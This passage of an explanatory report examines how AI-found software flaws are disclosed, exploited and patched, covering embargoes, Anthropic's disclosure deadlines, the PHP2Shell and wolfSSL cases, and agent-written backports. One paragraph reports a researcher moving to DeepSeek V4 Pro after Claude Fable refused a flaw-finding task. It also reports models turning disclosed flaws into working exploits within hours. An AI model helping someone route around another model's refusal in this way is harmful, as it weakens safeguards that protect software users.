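| 54 | The finder publishes full technical details | Everyone, with less work to do | The remaining phones, printers |
| 400 | The printer manufacturer ships an update, if it ever does | Everyone | Printers whose owners don't install it |

The photo site is in most danger between days 20 and 24, when the fix is public but not yet in a release. Merging and releasing the fix on the same day would remove that four-day gap. It would do little for the printers, which remain exposed for more than a year after attackers can read the fix.

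### How fast attackers move

The usual measure of speed is time to exploit:

$$\text{time to exploit} = \text{date of first known attack} - \text{date the patch became available}$$

Czarniak (2026), in *Demystifying AI Exploits*, reports that Mandiant's latest average time from patch to first attack is −7 days, which means that attackers started an average of seven days before the patch.

That average is easy to misread. It covers only flaws that somebody attacked, and most flaws never reach that group. A few very early attacks can also pull it down a long way. cPanel, a commercial control panel for web hosting, had a flaw that attackers were trying to use by 23 February 2026, about 64 days before any patch or warning, according to webhosting.today's *The cPanel zero day was active for 64 days before anyone knew* (2026). Eight flaws first attacked on the day of their patch and one like cPanel's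 would together average about −7 days, even though eight of the nine attacks didn't come early at all. (This is only an illustration, and Mandiant's figure doesn't include the cPanel case.)

A negative average is evidence that attackers find some flaws by themselves, which is a reason to find and patch flaws sooner. It can't show that attackers learn from published fixes, because they can't learn from a fix before it exists. Evidence of that has to come from attacks that start after a patch.

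The security firm Searchlight Cyber used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find two flaws in WordPress, the software behind many websites. Together, the flaws let a stranger run commands on a standard WordPress site. They became public on 17 July 2026, along with a fix. ELLIO, which monitors attack traffic, reports in *wp2shell in the wild under 48 hours from patch to mass exploitation* that the first probe came the next morning, a working attack that evening, and mass exploitation about 16 hours after the first probe. ELLIO infers from the speed that attackers had read the fix. That is likely, though they could also have used the technical analyses that several security teams published within a day or two.

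Wiz's *Exploitation in the Wild of wp2shell* (2026) also reports that attackers were leaving web shells, small programs that let an intruder return later, on vulnerable servers. A web shell can remain after the owner installs the patch, so a site that updated on the third day also had to be checked for intruders. WordPress forced automatic updates on sites that supported them, which must have spared many owners this work.

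Searchlight Cyber says its customers could assess their exposure more than two days before the patch and the public warning. This helped them, but every extra person who knows about a flaw early might leak it.

The WordPress case wasn't unusually fast. *React2Shell Reflections* (Jones, 2026) reports that a working proof of concept for React2Shell, a flaw in the web framework React, was public within 30 hours of the patch's release on 3 December 2025.

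Exploits for known flaws have also become cheap. Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (2026) cites a report from Anthropic that Claude Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and the Windows kernel into working exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each. Windows is closed source, so keeping source code private is at best a partial defence. A skilled team produced these exploits with a model most people couldn't use at the time, and an attacker also has to find victims and get past their other defences. Still, $2,000 is small compared with the millions a ransomware attack can earn.

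### Madhavapeddy's argument against embargoes

An embargo is an agreement to keep a flaw secret until a set date. Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge and a core maintainer of the OCaml programming language's compiler, argues that agents have made embargoes much weaker. As Willison (2026) summarises the argument in *51 posts tagged “ai-security-research”*, open-source maintainers normally share a patch and discuss it for a few days, and a release within a week or two is reasonable. This is safe only if outsiders don't work out what the patch is for before the release.

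Madhavapeddy reports that about ten minutes after OCaml developers shared one patch for discussion, a website was receiving probes for the kind of flaw the patch fixed. Madhavapeddy then found in a test that an agent could find a flaw from a small hint. When Claude Fable refused the task, Madhavapeddy switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro. Madhavapeddy concludes that a rumour of a bug may now be enough to find it, so projects need to patch and release in less time than embargoes allow.

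The experiment with agents is more convincing than the ten-minute figure, because automated scanners constantly test websites for common flaws and some of the probes might have arrived anyway. The experiment also shows that one company's refusals offer limited protection when an attacker can use another model.

A patch gives away more than a vague warning because it shows the exact lines that changed. An agent told only that "a serious PHP flaw is coming" still has a huge codebase to search. Madhavapeddy's argument is therefore strongest against discussing security patches in public. A privately reported flaw can still stay secret if outsiders don't learn which file or function it affects, at least until somebody else finds it.

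Fast releases are hard for volunteers. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying tool rclone, wrote on the forum Hacker News that the project received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in one month this summer. GitHub was taking three to four weeks to assign CVE identifiers, up from two or three days, so Craig-Wood had to publish fixes without them. Users whose inventory software relies on CVE identifiers may not have noticed that those releases were urgent.

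### Anthropic's shorter deadlines

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says that the 90-day disclosure window made sense when a flaw could be expected to stay private for months. It says this is no longer realistic because when one model finds a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too. The updated timelines apply to flaws that Anthropic reports on or after 1 January 2027.

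| Deadline | Reports before 2027 | Reports from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a high- or critical-severity flaw | 90 days | 30 days |
| Publish any other flaw | 90 days | 45 days |
| Turn to an outside coordinator if the maintainer doesn't reply | 30 days | 15 days |
| Publish full technical details after a patch | 45 days | 30 days |
| Publish a flaw that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |

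The new deadlines have two main exceptions. Anthropic will agree a different schedule with the vendor when a fix is hard to deploy, as in critical infrastructure, or requires a change to a technical standard. The deadlines also don't apply to AI findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner. Zorz (2026) points out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that Anthropic hasn't said which deadline applies to those findings. This could matter a great deal, since most of Anthropic's reports so far have gone out without an outside check.

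A shorter deadline protects users only if it leads to an earlier fix. Suppose Thumbkit's maintainer needs 60 days. Under the old terms, her users spend those 60 days exposed to anyone who has found the flaw independently. Under the new terms, they face the same risk for 30 days, and then the flaw is public and unpatched for another 30. If the deadline persuades her to finish in 25 days, her users are better off.

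She may not be able to work that fast. At the earlier example's rate of one fix a week, she can fix about 12 serious flaws in 90 days but only four in 30. If a finder sends her ten at once and publishes them after 30 days, six will still be unpatched. Anthropic acknowledges the extra pressure and promises to include a patch or workaround where possible, and to agree on a sustainable pace before sending many findings to one project. For a maintainer like her, the agreed pace probably matters more than the length of the window.

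A 30-day deadline could be difficult to meet. Some high- and critical-severity flaws in Anthropic's older reports have already passed the 90-day deadline without public disclosure. On 16 November, Anthropic said it was giving their maintainers another 30 days, after which it will publish the reports. It hasn't said how many there are. If the maintainers couldn't fix these flaws in three months, a one-month deadline won't help unless somebody also does more of the work.

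### How often two finders find the same flaw

Whether 90 days is too long depends on how quickly other people find the same flaw. If the chance of this is $q$ each month, the chance that nobody else has found it after $n$ months is

$$(1-q)^n$$

If others have a 2% chance of rediscovering a flaw each month, it has a 98% chance of staying secret for one month and a 94% chance for three, so a long disclosure window adds little risk. At a 20% monthly chance, those figures fall to 80% and 51%. Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery but hasn't published a rate.

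VulnCheck compared two versions of Anthropic's ledger and found that the number of entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 on 8 September to about 1,650 on 2 November (its text gives 1,654 and its table 1,670). VulnCheck sees this as confirmation of its warning that other people would find and fix flaws while Anthropic's reports waited.

Some of the duplicates are probably rediscoveries, but the count jumped too suddenly to be a reliable measure of rediscovery. Other finders are unlikely to have matched two of Anthropic's findings by September and then more than 1,600 in the next eight weeks. Anthropic more likely checked for duplicates in bulk, since it updates the ledger only in occasional large batches. The label may also cover flaws that Claude reported twice or that maintainers already knew about.

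The share of duplicates also depends on the denominator. VulnCheck divides the duplicates by all 37,966 candidates and gets 4.4%, but nobody has examined most of those candidates closely enough to recognise a duplicate. If all the duplicates are among the ledger's 7,349 entries, the share is about 23%. Neither figure is a monthly rate, which Anthropic could provide by publishing when it found each flaw, when someone else reported it, and whether they were from another organisation.

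Even this would count only the finders who report flaws, and attackers usually keep the flaws they find secret. But if several defenders find the same flaw within weeks of each other, it would be unwise to assume that attackers with similar models haven't found it too.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The best-documented recent case involves two flaws in PHP, the language used by roughly 70% of websites. Calif and Wiz found them independently, and researchers call the pair PHP2Shell. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) confirms that both could, under the right conditions, let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

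*PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that one of the flaws had been known since an outside audit in 2024. Nobody then knew how to use it to run code, and every possible repair risked slowing PHP down or breaking other software. Work on a fix stopped and restarted for months before AI-assisted researchers showed how dangerous the flaw was.

| Date | Event |
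|---|---|
| 11 August 2026 | Calif reports the flaws to the PHP project |
| 19 August | Wiz finds the first flaw, and reports its findings on 24 August |
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempted attack |
| 20 October, about 15:00 UTC | The two CVE identifiers appear on public forums |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP announces that patches are coming |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif mistakenly publishes a video of its attack working |
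| 21 October, early | Chainguard ships software that contains the fix |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the patches, a day earlier than planned |
| By 19 November | PHP releases a further patch because the first was incomplete |

Wiz found the first flaw eight days after Calif's report, and OpenAI and Trail of Bits found the same flaws in their own audits. This is strong evidence that rediscovery can be fast, at least when several teams use the newest models to audit the same important project.

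Calif's report stayed secret for 70 days, although several companies knew about it. It came out because somebody posted the CVE identifiers and Calif accidentally published its video. The PHP Foundation says the video helped others develop exploits faster, though it saw no working exploit among those circulating on the evening of 20 October.

The attempted attack on 17 October complicates this account. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) dates it to four days before the patches, which was three days before the leak. If it was a real attack on these flaws, somebody had either found one independently or heard about it privately. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (2026) also reports that several security firms saw attempts before the patches.

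Chainguard had received the fix in advance so that its customers could update as soon as the embargo ended. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of exploits justified shipping it early. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) argues that those reports don't hold up. Even if they did, Chainguard would have done better to send the evidence to the PHP team, which had said publicly that it would release early if it saw evidence of attacks (Poireault, 2026, *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*). By acting alone, Chainguard protected its own customers but let attackers study the compiled fix for hours before other users could install it.

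Attack attempts continued on the day of the release, and hundreds of websites went offline while their owners prepared. The security firm watchTowr saw attempts against both flaws but didn't establish how many organisations attackers had broken into (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*). Nine days later, Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, judged that mass website hacks had been largely averted. The danger remained because the patches covered only PHP 8.2 and later, and Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reports that the first fix was incomplete.

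The case supports both sides of the argument about deadlines. Without a deadline, a known flaw stayed unpatched for about two years, but the fix took 71 days even after the project made it a priority. A 90-day window would have left ample time. A 30-day window would have ended on 10 September, leaving most of the world's websites exposed to a published flaw for 41 days. Anthropic would presumably have agreed to an extension, but its stated exceptions don't clearly cover fixes that might break other programmers' software. Adding an exception would be sensible for flaws where the maintainers are working hard on a fix and a rushed release could do serious damage.

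### Two exploited CVEs out of 442

Attackers are known to have exploited only two (0.45%) of the 442 CVEs that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. VulnCheck cites this as a reason to doubt that the flaws are much use to attackers, and so to doubt Anthropic's warnings about a new era of vulnerability discovery.

The low share isn't unusual. Attackers use very roughly 1% of all CVEs, judging by VulnCheck's count of 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year and the about 93,000 CVEs that had appeared by early November. At that rate, about four of Anthropic's 442 would have been exploited, and the difference between four and the actual two could easily be chance.

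The count also doesn't measure how many attacks the programme prevented. Suppose attackers would eventually have found and used 40 of the 442 flaws, but users installed the patches first. The number of exploited CVEs would still be two, just as it would if attackers had no interest in the other 440. Distinguishing these cases would require knowing what attackers would have done if nobody had fixed the flaws.

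The number could also rise later because many of the CVEs are only a few months old, attackers can keep using a flaw for years on machines that nobody updates, and some attacks go unnoticed. The 442 also leave out the thousands of findings that have no public CVE yet.

The count is more useful as evidence of how much publishing fixes helps attackers. Attackers could use each of the 442 CVEs as a hint about flaws in unpatched copies, but only two are known to have led to attacks so far. Attackers can move fast when a flaw affects a large share of the web, as they did with WordPress and PHP, but they seem to ignore most other fixes for now. This may change if exploits become much cheaper than $2,000.

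Decoy servers could provide better evidence. Darktrace, a security firm, set one up to watch for attacks on React2Shell, and a scanning programme could set up its own, running old versions of the software it has helped patch. The decoys would record how often attackers try each flaw after its fix appears. They couldn't show how many of those attackers would have found the flaw without the fix, so the programme would also need to know how often other researchers independently report the same flaws.

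## How fixes reach older versions and copied code

Merging a fix repairs only the copy of the code in the project's own repository. Users run other copies, such as numbered releases, Linux distribution packages, and code that other programmers pasted into their projects years ago. Somebody has to repair or replace each of these.

### From the repository to a running program

| Step | Who acts | What they do for Thumbkit |
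|---|---|---|
| Tagged release | Thumbkit's maintainer | Marks the repaired code as version 2.4.1 |
| Package registry | The maintainer, or a script she has set up | Uploads 2.4.1 so that other projects can download it |
| Linux distribution | The distribution's packagers | Adopt 2.4.1, or add the fix to the older version they ship |
| Dependent project | That project's maintainers | Test with 2.4.1 and, if necessary, make a release of their own |
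| Rebuilt application | The photo site's engineers | Rebuild the site with the repaired library and restart the servers |

The registry and the distribution deliver fixes separately. If a program loads the distribution's copy of Thumbkit, an administrator can fix the flaw by updating the operating system. That update doesn't fix programs that carry their own copy.

One fix can also need several releases. In the graph below, each arrow points to software that uses the library before it.

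```
Thumbkit 2.4.0 --> Mosaic 5.1.0 --> Albumkit 1.8.0 --> photo site
      |
      +----------> chat app
```

The chat app's developers can adopt Thumbkit 2.4.1 as soon as it appears. The photo site's engineers never chose Thumbkit and may not know they have it. If Mosaic and Albumkit accept any compatible newer version, the engineers only have to rebuild the site. But if each requires one exact version, as some projects do to avoid surprises, Mosaic's maintainers have to release 5.1.1 with the new Thumbkit, and then Albumkit's have to release 1.8.1 with the new Mosaic. If each team takes a month, the site gets the fix two months late. Many package managers let the engineers force the newer Thumbkit into the build, though Mosaic's maintainers may never have tested that combination.

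Hasan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation*, followed 832 CVEs in Java libraries from the fix to the projects that use them. For about 82% of the CVEs with complete dates, a repaired release was available before the flaw appeared in NIST's database. For the rest, the flaw was public before users could install a repaired release, sometimes for more than four months. Most users updated late even when a repaired release was ready. Of the 1,677 updates to a repaired version that the researchers observed, 85% came after the database entry.

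Automation seems to get fixes adopted much faster. GitHub's Dependabot can propose an update whenever a dependency has a new version. Projects with this setting on took a median of 10.4 days to adopt a repaired release, compared with 110.6 days for projects without Dependabot. Careful teams are more likely to turn it on, so the tool may not account for the whole difference. Only 8.5% of the updates were in projects that had the setting on at the time. In a sample of the discussions behind these updates, only 7% mentioned the vulnerability, so most projects got the fix through routine maintenance.

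These medians leave out projects that never updated. Hasan and colleagues counted 44,450 cases in which a project was exposed to a flaw, and observed an update in fewer than 4% of them. A tenth of the CVEs accounted for 72% of the cases, so a scanning programme could reach many projects by following a few of its fixes downstream.

Updating within hours is also risky, because attackers sometimes publish malicious versions of popular libraries. Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* found that half of organisations use some libraries within a day of their release. A team could wait a few days before routine updates and make an exception for serious security fixes. That only works if the maintainer says which releases contain those fixes, but 43% of the fixes in the Java study had no public link to a vulnerability.

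Containers add more copies to rebuild, because developers usually build a container image (the packaged file from which a container starts) on top of a base image that someone else maintains. UMIACS's *UMD Study Finds Critical Cloud Security Patches Often Never Reach Their Destination* (2026) reports that, in an analysis of more than 750,000 images over six years, 78% of the vulnerabilities with an available patch stayed exposed for over 30 days. Abandoned base images accounted for 11% of the flaws that were never fixed, and developers often couldn't tell which organisation was supposed to act.

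### Versions that need a fix of their own

Suppose a hospital's software works only with Thumbkit 1.9, because version 2 changed how programs call the library. The hospital can't use the fix in release 2.4.1 until somebody writes a backport, a version of the fix adapted to 1.9. A flaw that has existed for years can affect many older versions. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) found that JavaScript packages got a fix an average of four years and 11 months after the first vulnerable version appeared. That average includes the time before anyone knew about the flaw, so it doesn't measure how fast maintainers work.

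*Automated Patch Backporting in Linux (Experience Paper)*, from 2021, reports that developers backported about 8% of all changes in the main Linux kernel to older versions, often more than a month later. According to a 2025 abstract from the software-testing conference ISSTA, distribution maintainers still decide by hand which fixes belong in which long-term version.

Once support for a version ends, its maintainers may not check whether a new flaw affects it. For example, when a flaw in the web server Tomcat was published in 2023, the maintainers neither checked nor fixed version 8.0.x (Plate, 2025). If the CVE entry doesn't list that version, a scanner can report it as safe.

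Maintainers can also fail to fix versions they do support. Roi Nisimi, a researcher at the security firm Orca, looked for fixes that were on a project's main branch (the line of code where new work goes) but missing from its latest release. He calls these backport gaps. In an interview, *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), he says the best clue was a change whose description cited a GitHub security advisory. In those cases the maintainers knew they were fixing a vulnerability, but some had no automation for copying fixes to releases, and others had a label for changes that needed a backport but never used it.

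Nisimi says he scanned "the entire internet" and got results "in the thousands". This suggests the problem is widespread, but measuring how common it is would require counting the releases searched and the gaps that maintainers confirmed. The method could also raise false alarms, because a release may contain the same repair under a different change number, or may never have had the flaw. A search that relies on advisory numbers would miss fixes that don't mention one. Still, an attacker can run the same search, and a maintainer can close a confirmed gap with a fix that already exists. A scanning programme should therefore check every supported release after a fix is merged before it counts the flaw as fixed.

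### Backports by agents

*PortGPT* (2025) presents an agent of the same name that adapts an existing fix to an older version of a program. The agent splits the patch into its separate blocks of changed lines and handles them one at a time. For each block, it searches the project's history to find where the old version keeps the same code and what has been renamed since. After editing each block to fit, it combines them, compiles the program and uses any error messages to revise the patch. With GPT-4o, this took less than three minutes and cost $0.19 on average.

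One kernel fix used a field called `ses_status`, which the old version didn't have, so the compiler rejected PortGPT's first attempt to backport the fix. PortGPT then looked up the old definition, found a similar field called `status`, and read in a comment that a different lock protected it. It changed the field and lock names in the patch to match.

The most convincing test used 18 kernel fixes that had failed to apply to Linux 6.1, a long-term version, and that nobody had adapted by hand. PortGPT backported nine of them, and the kernel's maintainers merged all nine. Of the other nine, seven failed because the code's structure had changed too much, and two applied without changes but broke something else. PortGPT also successfully backported 10 of 16 fixes to older versions of Ubuntu, a Linux distribution.

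In *Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested PortGPT and other tools on 634 newer cases in C and C++. PortGPT did best, but its success depended heavily on how much the code had changed. The Thumbkit examples are invented.

| What the older version needs | Thumbkit example | PortGPT's success |
|---|---|---|
| The same patch in the same place | Version 2.3 has an identical loader | 85.2% |
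| The same patch in another place | The loader is 200 lines further down | 74.4% |
| Different names | `width` is called `w` | 49.4% |
| Different logic | Version 1.9 calculates the size in three functions | 24.0% |

Git, the program most projects use to track changes, can already copy an identical patch to another version with an ordinary command, so projects should try that before using an agent. People most need help with the cases in the last row. In one case, the main kernel passed a new setting inside a data structure that the older code didn't have. A correct backport had to pass the setting through four functions in turn. PortGPT changed only the declarations, got one detail in them wrong, and left out all eight changes to the working code. Incomplete changes of this kind caused 39% of the failures that Yang and colleagues examined across the tools, and malformed or misplaced patches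 caused another 45%.

A backport can also look complete when it isn't. A fix for the Go language changed a function that didn't exist in the older version, and PortGPT wrongly concluded that no backport was needed. In a kernel case, the older version had the same flaw in a second function, which PortGPT left unpatched. Its developers advise people to treat its output as suggestions and review each patch by hand.

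The percentages in the table may be a little low, because the researchers judged each patch mainly by comparing it with the maintainers' own backport. *BackportBench* (2025) argues that requiring equivalence is often too strict. Running the code would be a better test, but only 45 of the 634 cases had a program that would build, a working test and a proof of concept. PortGPT passed 36 of those 45. A general coding agent using the same model passed 17, so PortGPT's tools for tracing code through a project's history probably help. PortGPT used GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Current models would probably do better, though switching to GPT-5 raised PortGPT's score on an earlier set of 146 hard cases only from 91 to 92.

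A programme that found the flaw can supply some of the missing tests. Every version of Thumbkit reads the same image format, so the agent can open its bad image in each supported version to see which are vulnerable, then open it again after each backport to check the fix. It should also check that each backport still opens ordinary images.

### Forks and pasted code

Dependabot can update Thumbkit in projects that list it as a dependency. A fork contains Thumbkit's code under another name, and a project whose programmer pasted in the image loader may not mention Thumbkit at all. In both cases, an update tool usually has no listing of Thumbkit to match, so the project's maintainers have to add the fix themselves.

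PANDA, a tool for analysing programs, began as a fork of the virtual machine software QEMU and has been developed separately for over a decade. QEMU's maintainers fixed a serious flaw, CVE-2019-13164, but PANDA's code still had it. In *Did You Forkget It?*, Lefeuvre, Reux and colleagues (2025) found such cases by searching Software Heritage, a public archive of source code and its history, for forks whose history includes the change that introduced a flaw but not the change that fixed it.

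Researchers started from 7,162 repositories with known flaws and found 2.2 million forks that might be affected. Many of these are probably personal copies that someone made to propose a change and then forgot. The researchers checked by hand 195 cases in popular projects where a fork seemed to have a serious flaw, and judged 135 (69%) to be real. Maintainers had confirmed nine. A programme could run the same search after each fix to find forks whose maintainers are worth contacting, though somebody would still have to check each match.

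Pasted code is harder to trace because it has no version history from the original project. An agent has to recognise the flaw from the code itself, as with ShadowMQ, a mistake copied from one model server to another.

### One old mistake in 1,756 projects

In *Eradicating the Unseen*, Akhoundali, Rietveld and Hamidi (2025) searched GitHub for a mistake that programmers had been copying since at least 2010. It occurs in small web servers written for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. The server adds the path from a web address to the name of its public folder and sends back the file at that location. Two dots in a path mean "go up one folder", so an attacker can request `/../../etc/passwd` to get out of the public folder and read the machine's list of users, an attack called path traversal.

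The code had spread through a popular snippet on GitHub, answers on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, and several courses. People warned about it from 2012 onwards, but others tried the attack and declared the code safe. Web browsers and curl normally remove the dots before sending a request, so those tests probably never reached the faulty code, but attackers can use a program that leaves the dots in.

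| Step | What remained |
|---|---|
| Search GitHub for five terms that the faulty code uses | 41,870 files in 40,546 projects |
| Check the code with Semgrep, which looks for risky patterns without running the program | 8,397 suspicious files |
| Start each program in a container | 4,489 that could be attacked |
| Try to read a file planted outside the public folder | 1,756 vulnerable |
| Have GPT-4 write a patch and test it | 1,600 with a working patch |
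| Send the maintainers full details | 464 projects |
| Fixed | 63 projects |

(The paper also counts 188 cases without a working patch, which would bring the total to 1,788 instead of 1,756.)

GitHub's search returns at most 1,000 results, so the researchers split it into smaller searches by repeatedly adding words from the files they had found. The count of 1,756 is convincing because the attack stage got each program to return a file it should have protected.

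The patches had weaker checks. GPT-4 had up to 20 tries at adding a line that refuses any address containing two dots in a row. The patched program had to start and serve its front page as before, and it had to block the attacks. A separate tool checked that the new line was in the right place. A patch that broke another page might still have passed. The rule also blocks harmless files with names like `holiday..jpg`, but the researchers chose it because it is short, works on every operating system and is easy for a maintainer to review.

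The researchers reported the flaw privately to 31 popular projects, and 13 of them (42%) fixed it. They publicly proposed a patch to another 433 projects, and 50 of those (12%) fixed it. Private contact may have helped, but popular projects also tend to have more active maintainers. Of the projects that received full details, 14% fixed the flaw, and these made up under 4% of all vulnerable projects. The researchers didn't contact most of the unpopular or abandoned projects. They also sent no patches to forks, although the most popular vulnerable project had more than 5,200 of them.

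Chatbots were adding new copies of the flaw. When the researchers asked several of them for a simple file server, 76 of 80 answers had the flaw, as did 56 of 80 when they asked for a secure one. These were older models such as GPT-3.5, so the rate may be much lower now.

An agent could improve several steps of this search. It could recognise copies that use different terms and start many of the 3,908 programs that the researchers' scripts couldn't run. The researchers started 30 of the most popular of these by hand and found that nine were vulnerable. An agent could also fit each patch to the project and run the project's own tests. Maintainers would still have to act on the reports.

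## Why closed products and devices stay vulnerable

Researchers were able to find 1,756 copies of one old web-server mistake because the copies were public. Nobody outside the manufacturer can easily run the same search on the software in an office printer. The printer is a closed system, meaning a product, device or service whose code outsiders can't inspect, rebuild or update. The printer's owner depends on somebody else to notice an upstream fix, build it into the product and deliver it.

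### Who can repair what

| Kind of system | Example with Thumbkit | Who knows what it contains | Who can rebuild it | Who can install the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary application | Chat app | The developer, except for parts it bought already compiled | The developer | The user, or the app store automatically |
| Hosted service | Photo site | The operator | The operator | The operator |
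| Embedded device | Office printer | The manufacturer and its suppliers, each in part | The manufacturer, sometimes only after a supplier acts | The owner, or the device itself if it updates automatically |
| Isolated industrial network | Control panels in a water plant | The equipment makers, and partly the plant's engineers | The equipment makers | Plant staff, often by hand during a shutdown |

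A hosted service can be the quickest to repair because one company does all three jobs. The photo site's customers get the fix without doing anything, but they can't check that they got it.

The printer is harder to patch. Its manufacturer may have bought a chip that came with ready-made software, including a compiled copy of Thumbkit. In that case, the manufacturer can't rebuild the library and has to ask the chip company for a fixed copy, but the chip company may have stopped supporting that software.

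The water plant has no internet connection, which keeps out most attackers but also prevents automatic updates. Staff have to carry in new software and install it when the plant can stop. Such isolation is seldom complete, because engineers bring in laptops and memory sticks, and equipment makers often want remote access for maintenance.

### Following one wolfSSL flaw downstream

wolfSSL is an open-source encryption library that is small enough for cheap devices, and Anthropic says billions of them use it. In early 2026, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in how the library checks certificates, the digital documents that websites and other servers use to prove their identity. The model also built a working attack. With a forged certificate, an attacker could run a fake banking site that looked genuine to the victim's device.

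An authority that devices trust issues each certificate. It calculates a digest, a short fingerprint of the certificate's contents, and signs it. A device repeats the calculation and checks the signature against the result. wolfSSL didn't check that the digest was long enough. An attacker can keep altering a fake certificate until its digest matches a signed one, which takes about $2^n$ attempts for an $n$-bit digest. No computer could make that many attempts for the usual 256-bit digest, but a hypothetical 32-bit digest would take about 4.3 billion, which is feasible on an ordinary laptop.

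wolfSSL released the fix in version 5.9.1 on 8 April 2026. The release notes, which Solar Designer (2026), in *wolfSSL 5.9.1 CVE and non-CVE fixes*, passed on to a security mailing list, describe 21 vulnerabilities. The certificate flaw, CVE-2026-5194, is the only critical one. It affects programs that check certificates and whose copy of wolfSSL was built with a common signature method, ECC, together with either of two others, EdDSA or ML-DSA. A manufacturer therefore has to know its build settings as well as its version number.

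The fix reached OpenWrt, an open-source operating system for routers, four weeks later, in release 25.12.3 of 6 May, which includes wolfSSL 5.9.1 (OpenWrt, 2026). The release's detailed changelog lists 33 CVE numbers under security fixes, but CVE-2026-5194 isn't among them, so anyone who searched it for the flaw would have missed the fix. Buildroot, which manufacturers use to assemble software for devices, also has the repaired version, according to Mind's *CVE-2026-5194*. Those manufacturers still have to rebuild their products with it.

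GL.iNet sells routers with its own firmware (the software built into a device), which it bases on OpenWrt. In a thread on the company's forum, *OpenWRT 25.12.3 fixes many CVE's*, customers complained that the firmware for its Flint 2 router still used an OpenWrt version from November 2025. Flint 2 owners can install ordinary OpenWrt instead, but users wrote that the newer Flint 3 isn't compatible with it. The routers weren't necessarily vulnerable, because GL.iNet's firmware may not use wolfSSL in the affected way. In *OpenWrt 24.10.6 released*, customers asked about an earlier batch of flaws, and the company said its developers would review whether each one affected its closed firmware. It had already dismissed several because the firmware didn't use the faulty components.

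Some vendors have said that some of their products are not affected by the flaw. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-5194* says that the MariaDB database includes a copy of wolfSSL, but that Red Hat builds it with OpenSSL instead. Microsoft says two of its products are unaffected.

Much less information is public about devices that did need the fix. In late May, Hardening Lab's *Dispatch 007*, an anonymous security newsletter, reported finding no firmware advisory for the flaw from Ubiquiti, Netgate, Fortinet or other major network vendors. That report needs checking, and the vendors may have acted since. The flaw's entry in GCVE (2026), a European vulnerability database, includes data up to 19 October and still lists only wolfSSL as an affected product. So outsiders can follow the fix as far as OpenWrt and Buildroot, but can't tell how many of the billions of devices have it.

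Device makers do sometimes publish this information. For an OpenSSL flaw from the same week, CVE-2026-28390, GCVE also lists two Siemens industrial products. One is fixed in version 5.0, and every version of the other is affected. Owners can act on that information, even if only by disconnecting the device.

There is no sign that attackers are using the wolfSSL flaw. CISA recorded no exploitation in April, and in October the chance of attacks within 30 days was about 0.3%, according to a forecasting model. But manufacturers are also falling behind on later fixes. *wolfSSL security advisory (AV26-643)* (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2026) reports that wolfSSL fixed further flaws in version 5.9.2 in June, and *wolfSSL 5.9.4 Release Blog* (Ishikiriyama, 2026) lists more fixes in version 5.9.4 on 28 September. A manufacturer that spent six months testing 5.9.1 would have shipped software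 already out of date.

### What holds manufacturers back

*Unknown components* can cause problems before anyone starts on a repair. Even IBM warns customers that it sometimes finds packages in its products that were missing from its records, and then has to deal with their old flaws. The printer manufacturer may have no record of Thumbkit if an engineer copied in the image loader ten years ago.

That engineer may also have modified the copy, for example to read the printer's own scan format. The upstream patch then doesn't fit, and somebody has to adapt it, as with a backport. The version number may also be misleading, because a copy labelled 1.9 could contain a later fix that the engineer added by hand, or lack a safety check that the original 1.9 had.

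*Static linking* increases the work of patching a library. When programs load a library from a shared file as they start, replacing that file repairs all of them. With static linking, the build tools copy the library's code into each program instead. If the printer's scanning, copying and web-page programs each contain Thumbkit, the manufacturer has to rebuild all three.

To rebuild a product's software, the manufacturer needs the original source code, the right compiler and the build settings used at the time. It may have lost its build tools when a supplier closed or an engineer left. An AI agent could perhaps reconstruct missing build scripts by trial and error. But many devices accept only firmware that carries the manufacturer's digital signature. If the manufacturer has lost the signing key, an agent can't recreate it, and an update may be impossible even if the code survives.

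*Testing and certification* take longer for a pump or a power controller than for a website, because a faulty update can injure someone. Some certificates also apply only to the exact version that a laboratory tested, so a four-line fix may require another review. The delay can last months. In January 2026, OpenSSL fixed CVE-2025-15467 (CVSS score 9.8), a flaw that AISLE had found. Siemens was still fixing it in its products in June, according to AhnLab's *Siemens Product Family June 2026 Routine Security Update Advisory* (2026).

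Support for a device can end before the device wears out. OpenWrt (2026) announced in March that version 24.10 would get no security updates after September. Hackread's *wolfSSL Vulnerability Hits IoT, Routers and Military Systems, Update to 5.9.1 Now* warns that many older routers and home appliances might never get the wolfSSL fix. Owners also can't assume that a product is safe because a vendor's security bulletins don't list it. IBM says its bulletins cover only supported products, and that older ones left out may still be affected.

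Even when an update exists, customers postpone it. Some can't easily work out which one they need. Dell's server controllers, for example, have their own version numbers, so to fix one group of OpenSSL flaws, an owner needs firmware 7.30.10.50 for the ninth generation and 1.30.10.50 for the tenth, according to GCVE. Customers with one Siemens industrial computer had to contact support to get the patch, according to a May notice from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. Others know which update they need but can't stop the machine to install it.

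These obstacles multiply:

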